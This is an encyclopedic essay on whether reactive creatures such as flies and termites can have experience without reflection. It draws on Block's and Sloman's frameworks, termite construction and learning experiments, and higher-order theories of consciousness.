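# Consciousness without reflection in reactive animals and simple agents, and its ethical implications

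## Experience, access and reflection

Consciousness without reflection is experience in a creature that cannot think about its own experience. Such a creature might see, smell or feel pain without noticing that it was doing so. Philosophers and biologists have raised the possibility mainly for insects, whose behaviour often looks like a set of triggered responses, but also for newborn children, people with some kinds of brain damage and simple robots. If a creature can suffer without knowing that it suffers, people who farm, poison or swat such creatures may have moral obligations to them.

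Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley, two philosophers who work on artificial intelligence, asked whether a fly is conscious of the hand coming down on it. The fly detects something, since it usually gets away. Sloman and Chrisley's answer depends on which layers of processing a fly has, but the question has several meanings that need to be separated before anyone can answer it. It can mean whether the looming hand looks like anything to the fly, whether the fly can use what it has detected for anything besides taking off, or whether the fly registers that it is seeing a hand or that it is frightened. One can hold without contradiction that the hand looks like something to the fly and that the fly has no idea that it is seeing.

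### Experience and access

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he called consciousness a "mongrel concept", one word for several quite different things, and complained that researchers kept switching between them.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" for the creature to be in it. Hearing a car on the left is like something for a person, and hearing it on the right is like something slightly different. If clover smells like anything to a honeybee, the bee has phenomenally conscious states, however little else goes on in it. Block admits that this points to experience rather than defining it, and thinks no one can do better. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith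 mostly writes "felt experience" instead, because he thinks "consciousness" misleadingly suggests sophistication even when an author disowns that suggestion.

A state is access-conscious if its content is available to guide reasoning, report and flexible action. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water can reach for it, ask for it, or infer that somebody else has been in the room. Block does not require speech, because he wants the definition to allow for chimpanzees, and he thinks much simpler animals have access consciousness too. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a review by Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), describes a possible case in bumblebees. Experimenters put plastic crab spiders on some artificial flowers, and padded pincers briefly trapped any bee that landed on those flowers. Afterwards the bees hesitated, scanned the flowers and usually rejected those with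 spiders, along with some that were safe. What the bees had learned about spiders affected several of their behaviours, but whether that counts as access consciousness depends on how much reasoning the definition requires.

Experience and access usually come together in people, which is why blindsight has had so much attention. People with damage to the primary visual cortex typically have a blind area in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing", yet some of them can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information unprompted. The psychologist Tony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block accepts the example, though he notes that these patients probably could not make out a glass. Several writers concluded that experience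 must be what lets a brain use its information rationally. Block objects that the patients seem to have lost both experience and access. The loss of access already explains why they do not use the information, so we can learn little from the case about what experience does. Similarly, anyone who infers from a fly's inflexible behaviour that it has no experience needs a further premise.

Block thinks experience and access can each occur without the other, at least in principle. He imagines a patient with "super-blindsight" who learns to prompt himself, so that he spontaneously knows there is an X in his blind area without having any visual experience of it. That would be access without experience, though Block knows of no actual case. His example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who suddenly realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street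 outside for some time. On Block's account, that person heard the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

He also gives the story a second ending, in which the person realises at noon both that there has been a noise and that *they have been hearing* it. This adds reflective access, a creature's ability to represent, notice or evaluate its own mental states. Block classes it as "monitoring consciousness" and distinguishes it from experience, whereas higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in it. The bumblebee on the lookout for spiders would have reflective access if it represented its own seeing, or its own uncertainty, as well as the spider.

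Having a concept of oneself is a separate capacity. Experimenters have painted spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised primates and watched what they did later in front of a mirror. Chimpanzees aged 7 to 15 usually try to wipe the spots off, but monkeys do not. Block accepts that this may be a test of self-consciousness, but says no one should deny that monkeys have pains.

### Good and bad feelings, and the detection of damage

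Sentience, in the sense that matters most for ethics, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A person enjoying a meal is sentient, and so is a honeybee if sugar tastes good to it. Some authors, such as the neurologist Todd Feinberg in *Neurobiological emergentism*, apply the word more widely, to every kind of felt experience. The narrower use distinguishes sentience from phenomenal consciousness, since a creature that saw colours but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient.

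Valence is the good or bad quality of an experience. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) gives the examples of frustration, anxiety, sadness and boredom, which all feel bad, and joy, contentment and serenity, which all feel good. Valence differs from arousal, which is how energised a state is. Alarm and boredom can both be unpleasant, but alarm is much higher in arousal. In insects, the usual candidate for valence comes from tests of "optimism". Chittka and colleagues report that bees respond more positively to an ambiguous signal after a surprise reward, and more cautiously after a simulated attack. If the rewarded bee's state feels like anything, it presumably feels good.

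It is hard to establish whether that condition is met, because philosophers disagree about what valence is. On one account, it is a raw feel, an immediate quality of the experience. Peter Carruthers holds that a pleasant experience of food represents the food as good for the eater, without using concepts to do so. Colin Klein and others take valence to be a sort of command, roughly "get more of this". A state that nobody feels cannot have valence on the raw-feel account, but Birch points out that it can on Carruthers's. A bee's brain might then represent things as good or bad while the bee felt nothing.

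Pain raises a similar problem, but the terms are well established. Nociception is the neural process of encoding harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. It can make a limb withdraw or raise the blood pressure, but UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* notes that it does not imply pain. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) gives the International Association for the Study of Pain's current definition of pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with tissue damage or resembling the experience of such damage. Either can occur without the other. Researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia, according to the review *The Consciousness of Pain*, and people with phantom limb pain feel pain in a limb they no longer have.

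Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, put black garden ants on a plate that slowly heated up. Four days after the experimenters had cut off the end of one leg, the injured ants began to speed up at 36 °C, while ants that had been handled the same way but not injured did so only at 38 °C. So the ants detect heat, and injured ants respond to it at a lower temperature. The experiment doesn't establish whether the heat hurts them, and Vorjans and colleagues say that measures of this kind can provide evidence of pain but never prove it.

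An animal's pain need not resemble a person's. Human pain has a sensory side, which locates the damage, and an affective side, which is how bad it feels. Some people with sepsis describe the affective side almost without the sensory side, as a feeling of impending doom with no particular location. Limited evidence suggests that sharks have nociceptors only around the head, and Birch speculates that a serious wound elsewhere on the body might feel to a shark rather like sepsis does to us.

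### A driver and a pothole

Suppose a driver on a familiar road is absorbed in conversation with a passenger. The driver steers around a pothole without pausing mid-sentence, and a minute later remembers nothing about it.

Information about the hole reached whatever controls the driver's hands. It is less clear how much access the driver had to it. If the passenger had immediately asked what that was, the driver might have said "a pothole", which would suggest that the information was available but unused. If the driver had had nothing to say, the steering would look more like a blindsight patient's guess. Reflective access played no part, since the thought "I am seeing a hole" never occurred. If the swerve also jolted a stiff neck and the driver shifted in the seat while still talking, nociception would be enough to explain the shift. But if the jolt hurt, even slightly, the driver also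 felt pain, which has negative valence. The driver remains sentient throughout, because sentience is a capacity that people do not lose by attending to something else.

Researchers disagree about whether the hole looked like anything to the driver. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, discusses a similar case, in which a driver "wakes up" in the car park at work with almost no memory of the trip. William James and John Searle thought that experience includes a broad periphery of things people are not attending to, which would include the road. Julian Jaynes and Daniel Dennett thought that people experience only one or a few things at a time, and David Armstrong found it evident that the absent-minded driver has no visual experience.

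Schwitzgebel finds that none of the obvious methods settles whether a driver who has forgotten the road experienced it at the time. We can't infer experience from the steering, since stimuli may influence behaviour without it, or rule it out because the driver has forgotten, since people can forget what they experienced. Introspection faces what he and others call the refrigerator-light problem. A child who opens the door to check will conclude that the light is always on, and a driver who stops to ask "am I seeing the road?" may cause the experience by asking.

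Experiments on attention have not settled the dispute either. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock flashed a cross for a fifth of a second and asked people to compare the lengths of its arms. Many failed to report a dot or a triangle that had unexpectedly appeared nearby, and Mack and Rock concluded that they had not experienced it at all. Schwitzgebel replies that they may have experienced it in some inchoate way that left them nothing to report. His caution also applies to apparent cases of experience without attention. Someone who suddenly notices that the clock has already struck twice may have experienced the chimes as they sounded, or may have stored them without experiencing them, and the same doubt applies to Block's example of the drill.

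Even if we settled the driver's case, the answer would not apply directly to the fly, because the driver can reflect and happened not to, while the fly may be unable to reflect at all.

### Three separate lacks

When people say that an insect merely reacts, they may mean that it lacks reflection, so it does not represent, notice or evaluate its own mental states. They may mean that it lacks planning, so it never represents and compares possible actions before acting. Or they may mean that it lacks an integrated model of the world, which would combine information from its different senses to represent where things are and where it is among them.

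A creature can model its surroundings without planning or reflecting on its own mind. The driver who swerved had a detailed model of the road but didn't plan the swerve or think about seeing. An animal that weighed two routes to food would be planning, but it wouldn't need to represent its own mind to do so. Other animals might have a model but never plan. Any animal that moves has to tell the changes it causes from the changes that happen around it, and Chittka and colleagues describe how animals use an internal copy of their own motor signals to cancel out the feedback from their movements. A creature could build on this until it had a good, constantly updated picture of itself among nearby objects, and still use it only to respond to whatever was closest. The simplest creatures might have only separate circuits, each connecting one sensor to one movement.

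In adult humans all three abilities occur together, so it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another. If experience requires thoughts about one's own states, a creature that models its surroundings very well but has no such thoughts has no experience. If experience requires only the model, the lack of such thoughts is irrelevant. On either view, evidence that an insect never plans does not by itself settle whether it has experience. Chittka and colleagues suggest that consciousness may have arisen because brains came to build a single, continually updated model of the animal in its surroundings, and they list planning among the advantages such a model might bring. On that account, a creature could have the model and never use it to plan.

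### The problem of report

Nobody can test directly for experience in an insect, because the usual test is self-report, which insects cannot give. Physiology News calls self-report the gold standard for pain in humans. The lack of a report does not show that there is no experience, but the official definition of pain used to encourage that inference. The 1979 version mentioned experiences "described in terms of such damage", which implies someone able to describe them. Peter Singer and two other philosophers, whom the revising committee consulted, objected that the definition confused being in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. The new version drops the phrase, and the notes that Raja and colleagues print with it add that inability to communicate does not rule out pain in humans or other animals. Researchers therefore have to rely on behaviour and neural activity, and behaviour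 can mislead. Animals given repeated shocks they cannot escape often stop trying to escape even when they later could. This looks like despair, but experimenters have produced the same effect in headless cockroaches.

In 1902, the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel published an essay on the mental abilities of ants and other insects. As Chittka and colleagues describe his view, Forel held that consciousness proper is the ability to introspect, and he reserved it for humans. But he firmly rejected the claim, popular at the time, that insects are reflex machines. He thought other animals could have a more basic kind of mind, made up of the things that humans can introspect, namely perceptual images, impulses of will, feelings and thoughts. He argued that each of us has direct access only to our own experience, so we already rely on analogy when we credit other people with it, and we can extend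 the same analogy to other animals. For his contemporary Buttel-Reepen, consciousness required unity and continuity of experience, the integration of all the senses into a whole, and a power of imagination. He doubted that insects had any of these and concluded that bees have either no consciousness or one of the lowest degree, though he also wrote that when they swarm it is as if they were "drunk with joy".

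## What a purely reactive creature is, and whether termites qualify

It is hard to assess whether insects are reflex machines without an account of what a reflex machine can do. Aaron Sloman supplies one by describing a mind the way an engineer might describe a large program, as a set of parts that take in information, process it and affect one another.

### Three layers and an alarm

*Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) divides the adult human mind into three layers that run at the same time and probably evolved at very different times. The oldest, the reactive layer, receives signals from the senses, the body and other parts of the mind. It contains many mechanisms working in parallel, each of which responds automatically when a signal meets its triggering condition. The response may be a movement or an internal change, such as making another mechanism easier to trigger.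 For example, someone carrying a hot pan tightens their grip when the pan tilts, without first considering alternatives.

The deliberative layer does "what if" reasoning. It draws on perception, long-term memory and current motives, and it needs a temporary workspace for describing things that are not happening. The cook might imagine putting the pan on the wooden counter, foresee a burn mark and choose the stove. Reactive mechanisms then help carry out the resulting plan. The workspace is limited, so the cook can't consider many options at once.

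Meta-management, the newest layer, monitors, classifies and evaluates what the other two are doing, and can redirect some of it. The cook may notice that they have been dithering and tell themselves to get on with it. But a grieving person may know that their thoughts keep going back to the dead and still be unable to turn them elsewhere. Sloman explains grief as a disruption of this layer, and infers that a creature without it cannot grieve.

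He adds an alarm mechanism, an extension of the reactive layer that receives input from all the main parts of the system and can send control signals to all of them. If a dog runs under the cook's feet, the alarm can stop the legs and interrupt the plan before the cook has identified the obstacle. The alarm has to act too quickly for elaborate inference, so it matches patterns, and a shadow can sometimes set it off by mistake. Experience can change which patterns trigger it. In people, a filter with an adjustable threshold partly protects the two slower layers from interruption, which is why someone in the middle of an urgent task may not notice an itch.

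If a fly has only the reactive layer, it has no plans for an alarm mechanism to interrupt, but the alarm can still make it stop grooming and take off. Sloman thinks many kinds of fear response require nothing more. Apprehension and relief would also require deliberation, since they concern things that might happen or might have happened. He classifies emotions by the mechanisms they need, so a fly could have fear in his sense whether or not the fear felt like anything.

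### What a reactive system may have

A purely reactive system can be much more sophisticated than a set of separate reflexes. It can have internal state. A hungry fly may approach the smell of fruit and a full one ignore it, because the level of sugar in the fly's body affects how it responds to the smell. It can also have feedback loops. When a gust turns the fly to the left, the image of the world slides across its eyes, and the fly steers right until the sliding stops.

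A reactive system can also settle conflicts. Suppose a fly's circuits for feeding and escape inhibit each other, so that the more active one controls the body. The fly will leave a weak sugar solution when a shadow passes but stay on a rich one. In a sense its nervous system compares the two options, as it appears to from outside, but it compares only the strengths of two signals and does not represent what would happen if the fly stayed.

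Learning doesn't require deliberation either. If a fly repeatedly gets sugar after smelling an odour, the connections between the odour and the feeding response may strengthen until the odour alone triggers the response. The fly then behaves differently because of its past, without recalling any earlier meal or imagining the next one.

In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman reserves serious introspection for systems that have a separate part observing the rest as it runs. That part must also describe what it observes in fairly general terms, such as "this problem is difficult" or "this is unlike anything I have seen", and keep the descriptions for later use. If feedback alone counted as reflection, every non-trivial program and every organism would be self-conscious, because even a program that tests whether two stored numbers are equal uses information about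 its own state. A fly's hunger signal meets none of Sloman's conditions. It carries information about the fly's body and affects what the fly does, but that does not mean the fly represents itself as hungry.

A purely reactive creature may still have an integrated model of its surroundings, since the term rules out planning and not modelling.

### The impossible store of rules

Sloman and Chrisley accept that a purely reactive system could in principle produce any behaviour that a planning creature produces. For each series of inputs, the system could have a rule that produces whatever the planner would do next. With enough rules, it would behave exactly like the planner over any fixed period without ever considering a possible action, but the number of rules needed makes this impossible in practice.

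A creature with 10 sensors, each either on or off, can receive 2^10, or 1,024, different readings at any moment. If it only had to respond to the current reading, 1,024 rules would cover every case. But if the right response can depend on everything it sensed over the last 30 time steps, it needs a rule for each of 1,024^30 possible histories, which is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms, so one rule per atom would cover one history in every 20 billion. If the creature sampled its sensors ten times a second, those 30 steps would last three seconds. Evolution also could not have selected the rules one by one, because no population of animals would ever encounter more than a minute fraction of the histories.

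The argument works against a literal list, but it is much weaker against reactive systems with internal state. Most histories share a response with many others, so a creature can group them together. If all that matters is how recently the first sensor came on, a counter from 0 to 30 can replace the entire table, and it fits in five bits of memory.

Planning is more useful when situations combine in ways that are harder to group together. Imagine a nest with ten chambers and twenty passages, each of which may be open or blocked. There are about a million patterns of blockage and 90 ways to choose a start and a destination, so a table of the best route in every case would need about 94 million entries. A planner needs a record of the twenty passages and a method for searching through them. But a creature that felt its way along the walls would often get there without a table or a map, though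 by a longer route.

To show that it plans, an animal has to do well across many new situations in a task where simple rules fail, not just behave in complicated ways. Even then, the argument is about how a creature stores what it needs to behave well. It gives no reason to think that a creature running on rules would lack experience, or that adding a search procedure would supply it.

### Does the fly see the hand?

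Sloman and Chrisley answer the question about the fly by saying that it has a kind of awareness unlike ours, and that we should not expect a yes or a no. Sloman describes this awareness as enough to trigger suitable internal and external reactions to the creature's surroundings and to some states of its own body. A purely reactive fly would detect the hand in this way, but would not foresee being swatted or classify what was happening to it as seeing. Sloman similarly says that a flea and the chimpanzee it bites are both aware of something, but in very different ways.

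Sloman refuses to answer yes or no because he takes "consciousness" to be a cluster concept. In his view, the word refers to a large, ill-defined collection of capabilities, and there may be no definite subset of them that is necessary or sufficient for a creature to be conscious. His example is a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and goes downstairs, and so must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs. Most people would say that anyone who sees things must be conscious and that anyone who is asleep must be unconscious. Both claims sound obvious, but together they imply that the sleepwalker is both conscious and unconscious.

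Sloman proposes replacing the one question with many. Researchers would define various types of pain by the information processing that each requires, and then investigate whether newborn babies can have type P5 or type P27, instead of arguing about whether newborns can feel pain. They could also ask whether flies deliberate. Sloman admits that such questions would be hard to answer, because neither anatomy nor behaviour reliably shows how a creature processes information. He puts a question mark after "insects" when he offers them as examples of creatures with only a reactive layer.

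This seems to replace the question about experience more than it answers it. Sloman would probably not object, since he calls the notion of consciousness worthless for scientific purposes and thinks that Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness merely moves "within a circle of ill-defined notions". He also holds that once we have fully described a creature's internal states and how they affect one another, it makes no sense to suggest that something might still be missing. If he is right, a complete account of the fly's capabilities would leave nothing more to ask about its experience. But this is a disputed philosophical position about experience in general, and the three-layer architecture doesn't help establish it. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the hand looks like anything to the fly can accept every detail of the architecture and still consider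 that question open.

The vagueness of the word doesn't settle the matter either, because a vague word can still have clear cases. "Bald" is vague, yet a man with no hair is bald, and a person with severe toothache is having an experience, whatever we decide about sleepwalkers. The fly might be a borderline case, and then "a variety of awareness" would be the best available answer. It might instead definitely have experiences or definitely lack them, with no way for us to check. The cluster-concept argument makes the first possibility more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

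The difference matters most for suffering. Sloman suggests that if an ant or a human infant lacks the architecture underlying what we normally call suffering, it may be incapable of suffering, and also of being contented. If that architecture includes meta-management, he is assuming that suffering requires reflection, which is the point in dispute. He explains sensory qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as the redness of a red patch, in a similar way. He thinks they arise when the meta-management layer has access to some of the information stores that perception uses, which would mean that a purely reactive fly has no qualia. A first-order theorist would reply that Sloman has explained how people come to notice their experiences, and that a creature might have experiences it never notices.

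### How termites build

Sloman and Chrisley give termites' "cathedrals" as an example of what reactive creatures can achieve. Colonies of millions of termites build mounds several metres tall, with elaborate outer features and networks of tunnels inside. According to *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*, the mounds of some species reportedly exceed 8 metres. People building something of that relative size would work from drawings under a site manager.

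In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation that needs neither, which he called stigmergy. Each insect's work changes the structure, and the changed structure affects what the next insect does there. Suppose a termite carrying a pellet of soil is slightly more likely to drop it where others have recently dropped theirs. The pellets are scattered at random at first, but by chance a few spots get more than others. Termites then drop more pellets at those spots, which makes further drops there more likely, and pillars rise without any termite having to know that there will be a pillar.

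For this to work, something has to mark the places where building has begun. The traditional candidate is a "cement pheromone", a chemical that termites would add to the soil they deposit and that would stimulate others to deposit more. The experimental support for it is weak, although several computer models assume it exists. Termites do recognise freshly deposited nest material, but they may only be drawn to the smell of the colony and then behave there as they would anywhere else. In 2017 Green and colleagues tracked individual workers of two mound-building species in experimental arenas. *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* reports that in the early stages of building, the termites concentrated their digging at a few sites, which then served as templates for where the soil went. The cement-pheromone models would suggest that early building centres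 on growing piles instead.

Termites in such experiments dig and build in nearly the same places, so it is difficult to tell what prompts each activity. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by providing loose pellets, so that the termites could build without digging. They put groups of 50 workers and 5 soldiers of the species *Coptotermes gestroi* on a disk of damp clay 5 cm across, scattered with pellets heated to 100 °C for an hour to remove any chemical marks. In 16 runs the disk had two clay pillars in the middle, each 6 mm high. A camera photographed the arena every 20 seconds for at least a day, and software detected where pellets had disappeared and appeared.

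The termites picked up pellets all over the disk and dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the clay. This was not because they spent more time in those places. They were seldom on top of the pillars, but very likely to drop something when they were there.

A pillar's tip is both the highest point around and the most sharply curved, so Facchini and colleagues ran 11 further trials with a small wall in place of the pillars. The top of a wall is equally high throughout but curves most at its two ends. In 7 of the 11 trials, the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends, which suggests that curvature, rather than height, guides where they build. In a computer model with a single rule, to add material where the surface bulges outward, growth started in roughly the same places as the termites' building.

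Curvature could not easily explain the deposits at the edge of the disk, where the clay sloped gently down to the dish. But damp clay met dry plastic at the edge, and water evaporates quickly at such a boundary, as it does from sharply curved surfaces. For a small wet sphere in still air, the evaporation rate per unit area is proportional to (h₁ − h₂)/R, where h₁ is the humidity at the surface, h₂ is the humidity far away and R is the radius, so halving the radius doubles the rate. To see where their arenas lost the most water, Facchini and colleagues prepared some without termites and wetted the clay with sodium bicarbonate solution, which leaves salt behind as the water evaporates. The salt collected on the pillars, the wall and the edge of the disk, closely matching where the termites had built.

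So the termites may simply be dropping pellets where the air dries fastest. They could very likely sense the difference, since Facchini and colleagues estimate that humidity in the arena changed by 10% or more over the length of a termite's body. But the evidence is correlational, and curvature and evaporation went together almost everywhere. Even the edge of the disk, which is nearly flat to a termite, is a thin, sharp rim of wet material up close. A stronger test would change the humidity of the air while keeping the shapes the same. The result on pheromones is firmer, because the termites reliably started building with clay and pellets that carried none. Facchini and colleagues don't rule out that pheromones do something else, such as bringing termites together, and they expect real nests to depend on more complicated rules.

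An earlier paper on the same computer model, *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features*, warns that curvature can guide building without termites responding to curvature as such. The shape of the pillar explains where the pellets go, but the termite may represent nothing about shape and may only register that a spot is dry.

Robots provide another kind of evidence that local rules are enough. In 2014 Justin Werfel and colleagues presented TERMES, a team of termite-inspired robots. *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) describes them as building three-dimensional structures without communicating directly, each responding to what the others have already built. TERMES shows that builders can coordinate through the structure itself, but a user specifies the finished structure in advance. The canal-digging agents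 in the 2026 paper are closer to termites in this respect, since nobody gives them a map of the canals to dig.

We can't infer much about the mind of an individual termite from the fact that termites build by stigmergy. People also make paths by stigmergy when they take a short cut across a lawn. The first few flatten the grass, which makes the same line easier for others to walk, and eventually there is a path that nobody designed, even though all the walkers are capable of planning. Because stigmergy can explain the mound, we don't need to credit termites with plans to account for it. They might still have plans, though, or feel something as they work.

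### What a single termite can learn

The better evidence about individual termites comes from testing them one at a time, but there is little of it. Norman, Gass and Judd (2023), in *Odorant Classical Conditioning in the Termite Zootermopsis angusticollis*, held termites in pipette tips and offered them a small brush dipped in maple extract, followed immediately by one dipped in sugar solution. None of the termites responded to the maple the first time. After four such pairings, 20 of the 23 trained termites made feeding movements in response to maple alone. None of the 10 control termites did, but these had received water instead of sugar. The result looks like ordinary association, but the experiment does not quite rule out that tasting sugar might make a termite readier to respond to any strong smell. A better control group would have received both maple and sugar, but at unrelated times.

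In *Termites can learn* (2024), Ding and Li put dampwood termites in a Y-shaped device and punished them for taking one of the two paths by exposing them to repellent odours, tea tree oil and lemon juice. They cleaned the device thoroughly between trials. Trained termites later chose the punished path less often than untrained ones did. Ding and Li conclude that termites can form "fear memory". The avoidance is evidence of memory, but it does not establish fear, because a weakened tendency to turn one way would produce the same behaviour.

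*Revisiting absent trails* (Ohzawa and Gunji, 2026) tested whether termites remember where they met a trail. Ohzawa and Gunji put a dot of ballpoint ink, which contains a substance that termites follow, on a sheet of paper covering half of a dish. Each termite began on or beside the dot's position and walked around for at least ten minutes before the experimenters removed the sheet. In the next ten minutes, termites that had met the ink entered a small circle around its former position 3.65 times on average, compared with 3.38 times for termites that had not. Ohzawa and Gunji treated this comparison as their primary test, and with 88 termites in the analysis, the difference was well within chance (p = 0.663).

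Over the following twenty minutes the groups diverged, and in the last ten the ink group averaged 4.91 visits and the other group 1.82. Several looser measures, such as approaches to a wider area around the dot, also favoured the ink group, with p-values between about 0.036 and 0.048. This is weak evidence, because the primary result was negative and there were so many comparisons. A little of the ink might also have seeped through to the paper underneath, although Ohzawa and Gunji argue that this would have produced a quicker and more precise effect than the one they saw.

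Older findings suggest that termites keep track of where they are. Harvester termites can remember the distance home in open ground. Formosan subterranean termites tend to dig tunnels away from the starting point even when experimenters have removed most outside cues, so they appear to use information from their own movements. This is some evidence for a simple spatial model, though one far simpler than a map that combines several senses.

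Both conditioning experiments used dampwood termites, which live in the wood they eat. Howse (1965), in *Nest Building Behaviour of the Termite Zootermopsis nevadensis (Hagen)*, notes that a close relative "builds no highly organized nest in nature". So the termites that have shown the clearest learning in these tests do not build large mounds.

Termites' responses can change, so they are not simple reflex machines, but they may well be purely reactive in Sloman's broader sense. Modified connections, some internal state and a running record of movement could explain everything the termites did in these experiments, and none of the tasks required them to compare possible actions. But researchers have rarely looked for planning in termites, and an experiment in a pipette tip would not reveal it. Termites are a reasonable example of a creature that may only react, as long as any conclusion about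 what they feel keeps that uncertainty.

### The termite and the colony

A termite colony can do things that none of its members can. Subterranean termites digging together, for example, can find short cuts that no single worker has surveyed. A colony of *Coptotermes gestroi* contains between about 100,000 and 4 million termites. Biologists often describe such a colony as a superorganism. *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* (2020) extends the idea to the relation between termites and what they build, since the termites would dry out or be eaten without the nest, which would crumble without them. The mound also serves as a kind of memory, because a worker responds to what others did earlier, although it may have met none of them and may remember nothing itself.

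An elaborate mound does not show that individual termites are clever, because a colony can do things that its members cannot. A termite could have an inner life even if the colony's organisation explained everything it did. People also form organisations that behave in ways none of them intended, and this has no bearing on whether those people have experiences.

Anyone who thinks that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the parts are made of, has to take seriously the possibility that the colony itself is aware of something. The building experiments give this possibility little support. On the stigmergic account, the state of a pillar affects the workers that walk past it. Nothing in the account brings information about that pillar together with information about the far side of the mound, and the theory is attractive because it explains how building can proceed without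 this. As a builder, the colony may be more purely reactive than the termites in it, some of which seem to know how far they are from home.

If a termite colony had experiences, they would not be the experiences of its workers, just as a person's headache does not belong to each of the person's neurons. If a million termites each felt something and their colony did too, there would be a million and one subjects. We therefore need separate evidence for whether termites feel anything and whether their colony does.

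## The argument that experience requires reflection

Some philosophers think that a creature that cannot represent its own mental states has no experiences. If they are right, and termites cannot do this, then termites feel nothing, however well they learn. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A mental state is conscious only if the creature is aware of being in it.
2. To be aware of being in a state, a creature must represent itself as being in that state.
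3. Purely reactive creatures do not represent any of their own mental states.
4. Therefore, purely reactive creatures have no conscious mental states.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to a higher-order theory of consciousness. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) survey the main versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. Premise 3 is a claim about animals and needs separate evidence, because a creature that never plans might still keep track of its own uncertainty.

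### Unconscious perception

The main motivation for higher-order theories is that most kinds of mental state seem to have both conscious and unconscious varieties. A patient known as D.F. has damage to both temporal lobes and can only guess whether a slot is upright or horizontal. Yet when she posts a letter through the slot, she turns the letter to the right angle almost as well as anyone else. Her brain registers the angle and uses it to guide her hand, but she does not seem to see it. Higher-order theorists say she lacks awareness of her own perceptual state, and they say the same about people with blindsight and the absent-minded driver.

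David Rosenthal, the best-known defender of a higher-order theory, argues against inferring experience from animal behaviour in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness* (2025). He points to masking experiments, in which a second image prevents people from noticing an earlier one that still affects what they do. If unconscious perceptions can guide behaviour in people, an insect's behaviour might show that it has mental states without showing that any of them are conscious. Rosenthal accepts that insects are sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, but he regards that as a different question from whether their mental states are conscious.

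This evidence gives less support to premise 1 than it seems to. Rosenthal treats sincere verbal report as the best test of whether a person's state is conscious, because a report expresses the person's access to their own states. By that test, any experience that people could not notice would count as unconscious, whether or not it felt like something. D.F.'s reports are good evidence that she is unaware of seeing the slot's angle. But to conclude that she has no experience of it, we have to assume that experience requires such awareness, which is premise 1. Most people find it hard to believe that she has a visual experience of the angle, but we can explain why she wouldn't in other ways. Robert Kirk, for example, suggests that conscious perceptions are those available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones only guide movement. That distinction does not involve representations of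 one's own mind.

Fred Dretske tried to find a direct counterexample to premise 1. In his example, you look carefully at two pictures of spots that are identical except that one has an extra spot. You might look straight at the extra spot, and so consciously see it, without realising that the pictures differ. Dretske concluded that you can have a conscious experience without being aware that you are having it. But you could be aware of seeing the spot and still not know that it is missing from the other picture, so the example doesn't show that premise 1 is false.

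### What the theories require of a brain

On Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when it is accompanied by a thought that one is in that state. A person with a conscious toothache has both the pain and a thought such as "I am in pain". The thought must not come from conscious inference, so a patient does not start to feel a desire to kill his boss just because his psychiatrist persuades him that he has one. The thought itself is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on forever. People have conscious thoughts about their own states only when they introspect, and Rosenthal does not think that experience requires introspection.

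A brain would need a great many of these thoughts, or a few enormously complicated ones, because people seem to experience so much at once. Someone looking down on a city from a tower, for example, sees trees, roofs, moving cars and thousands of shades of colour. One reply is that experience contains much less detail than people suppose. In experiments, people often miss quite large changes to a picture they are looking at, and they may have the impression of a rich scene only because they find detail wherever they direct their attention.

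Peter Carruthers avoided this problem by requiring only that a perception be available to a system that could form thoughts about it. On this view you can experience the whole city without having any of the thoughts. Rosenthal objected that merely being disposed to have a thought does not make anyone aware of anything. Carruthers's answer relied on the theory that what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. Some blind people wear a device that converts images from a camera into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first they feel tickling, but after controlling the camera for a while, they perceive objects in front of them. The stimulation stays the same, but their brains use it differently. Carruthers thought that, similarly, when a perception of red is available to a system with the concept of experience, the perception represents both red and the experience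 of red.

Reflecting on experience requires a creature to have the concept of experience, and researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees have it. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, accepted that few animals were likely to have phenomenal consciousness. But he denied that this would make animals' psychology radically different from ours, because he thought phenomenal consciousness might play almost no role in human thinking.

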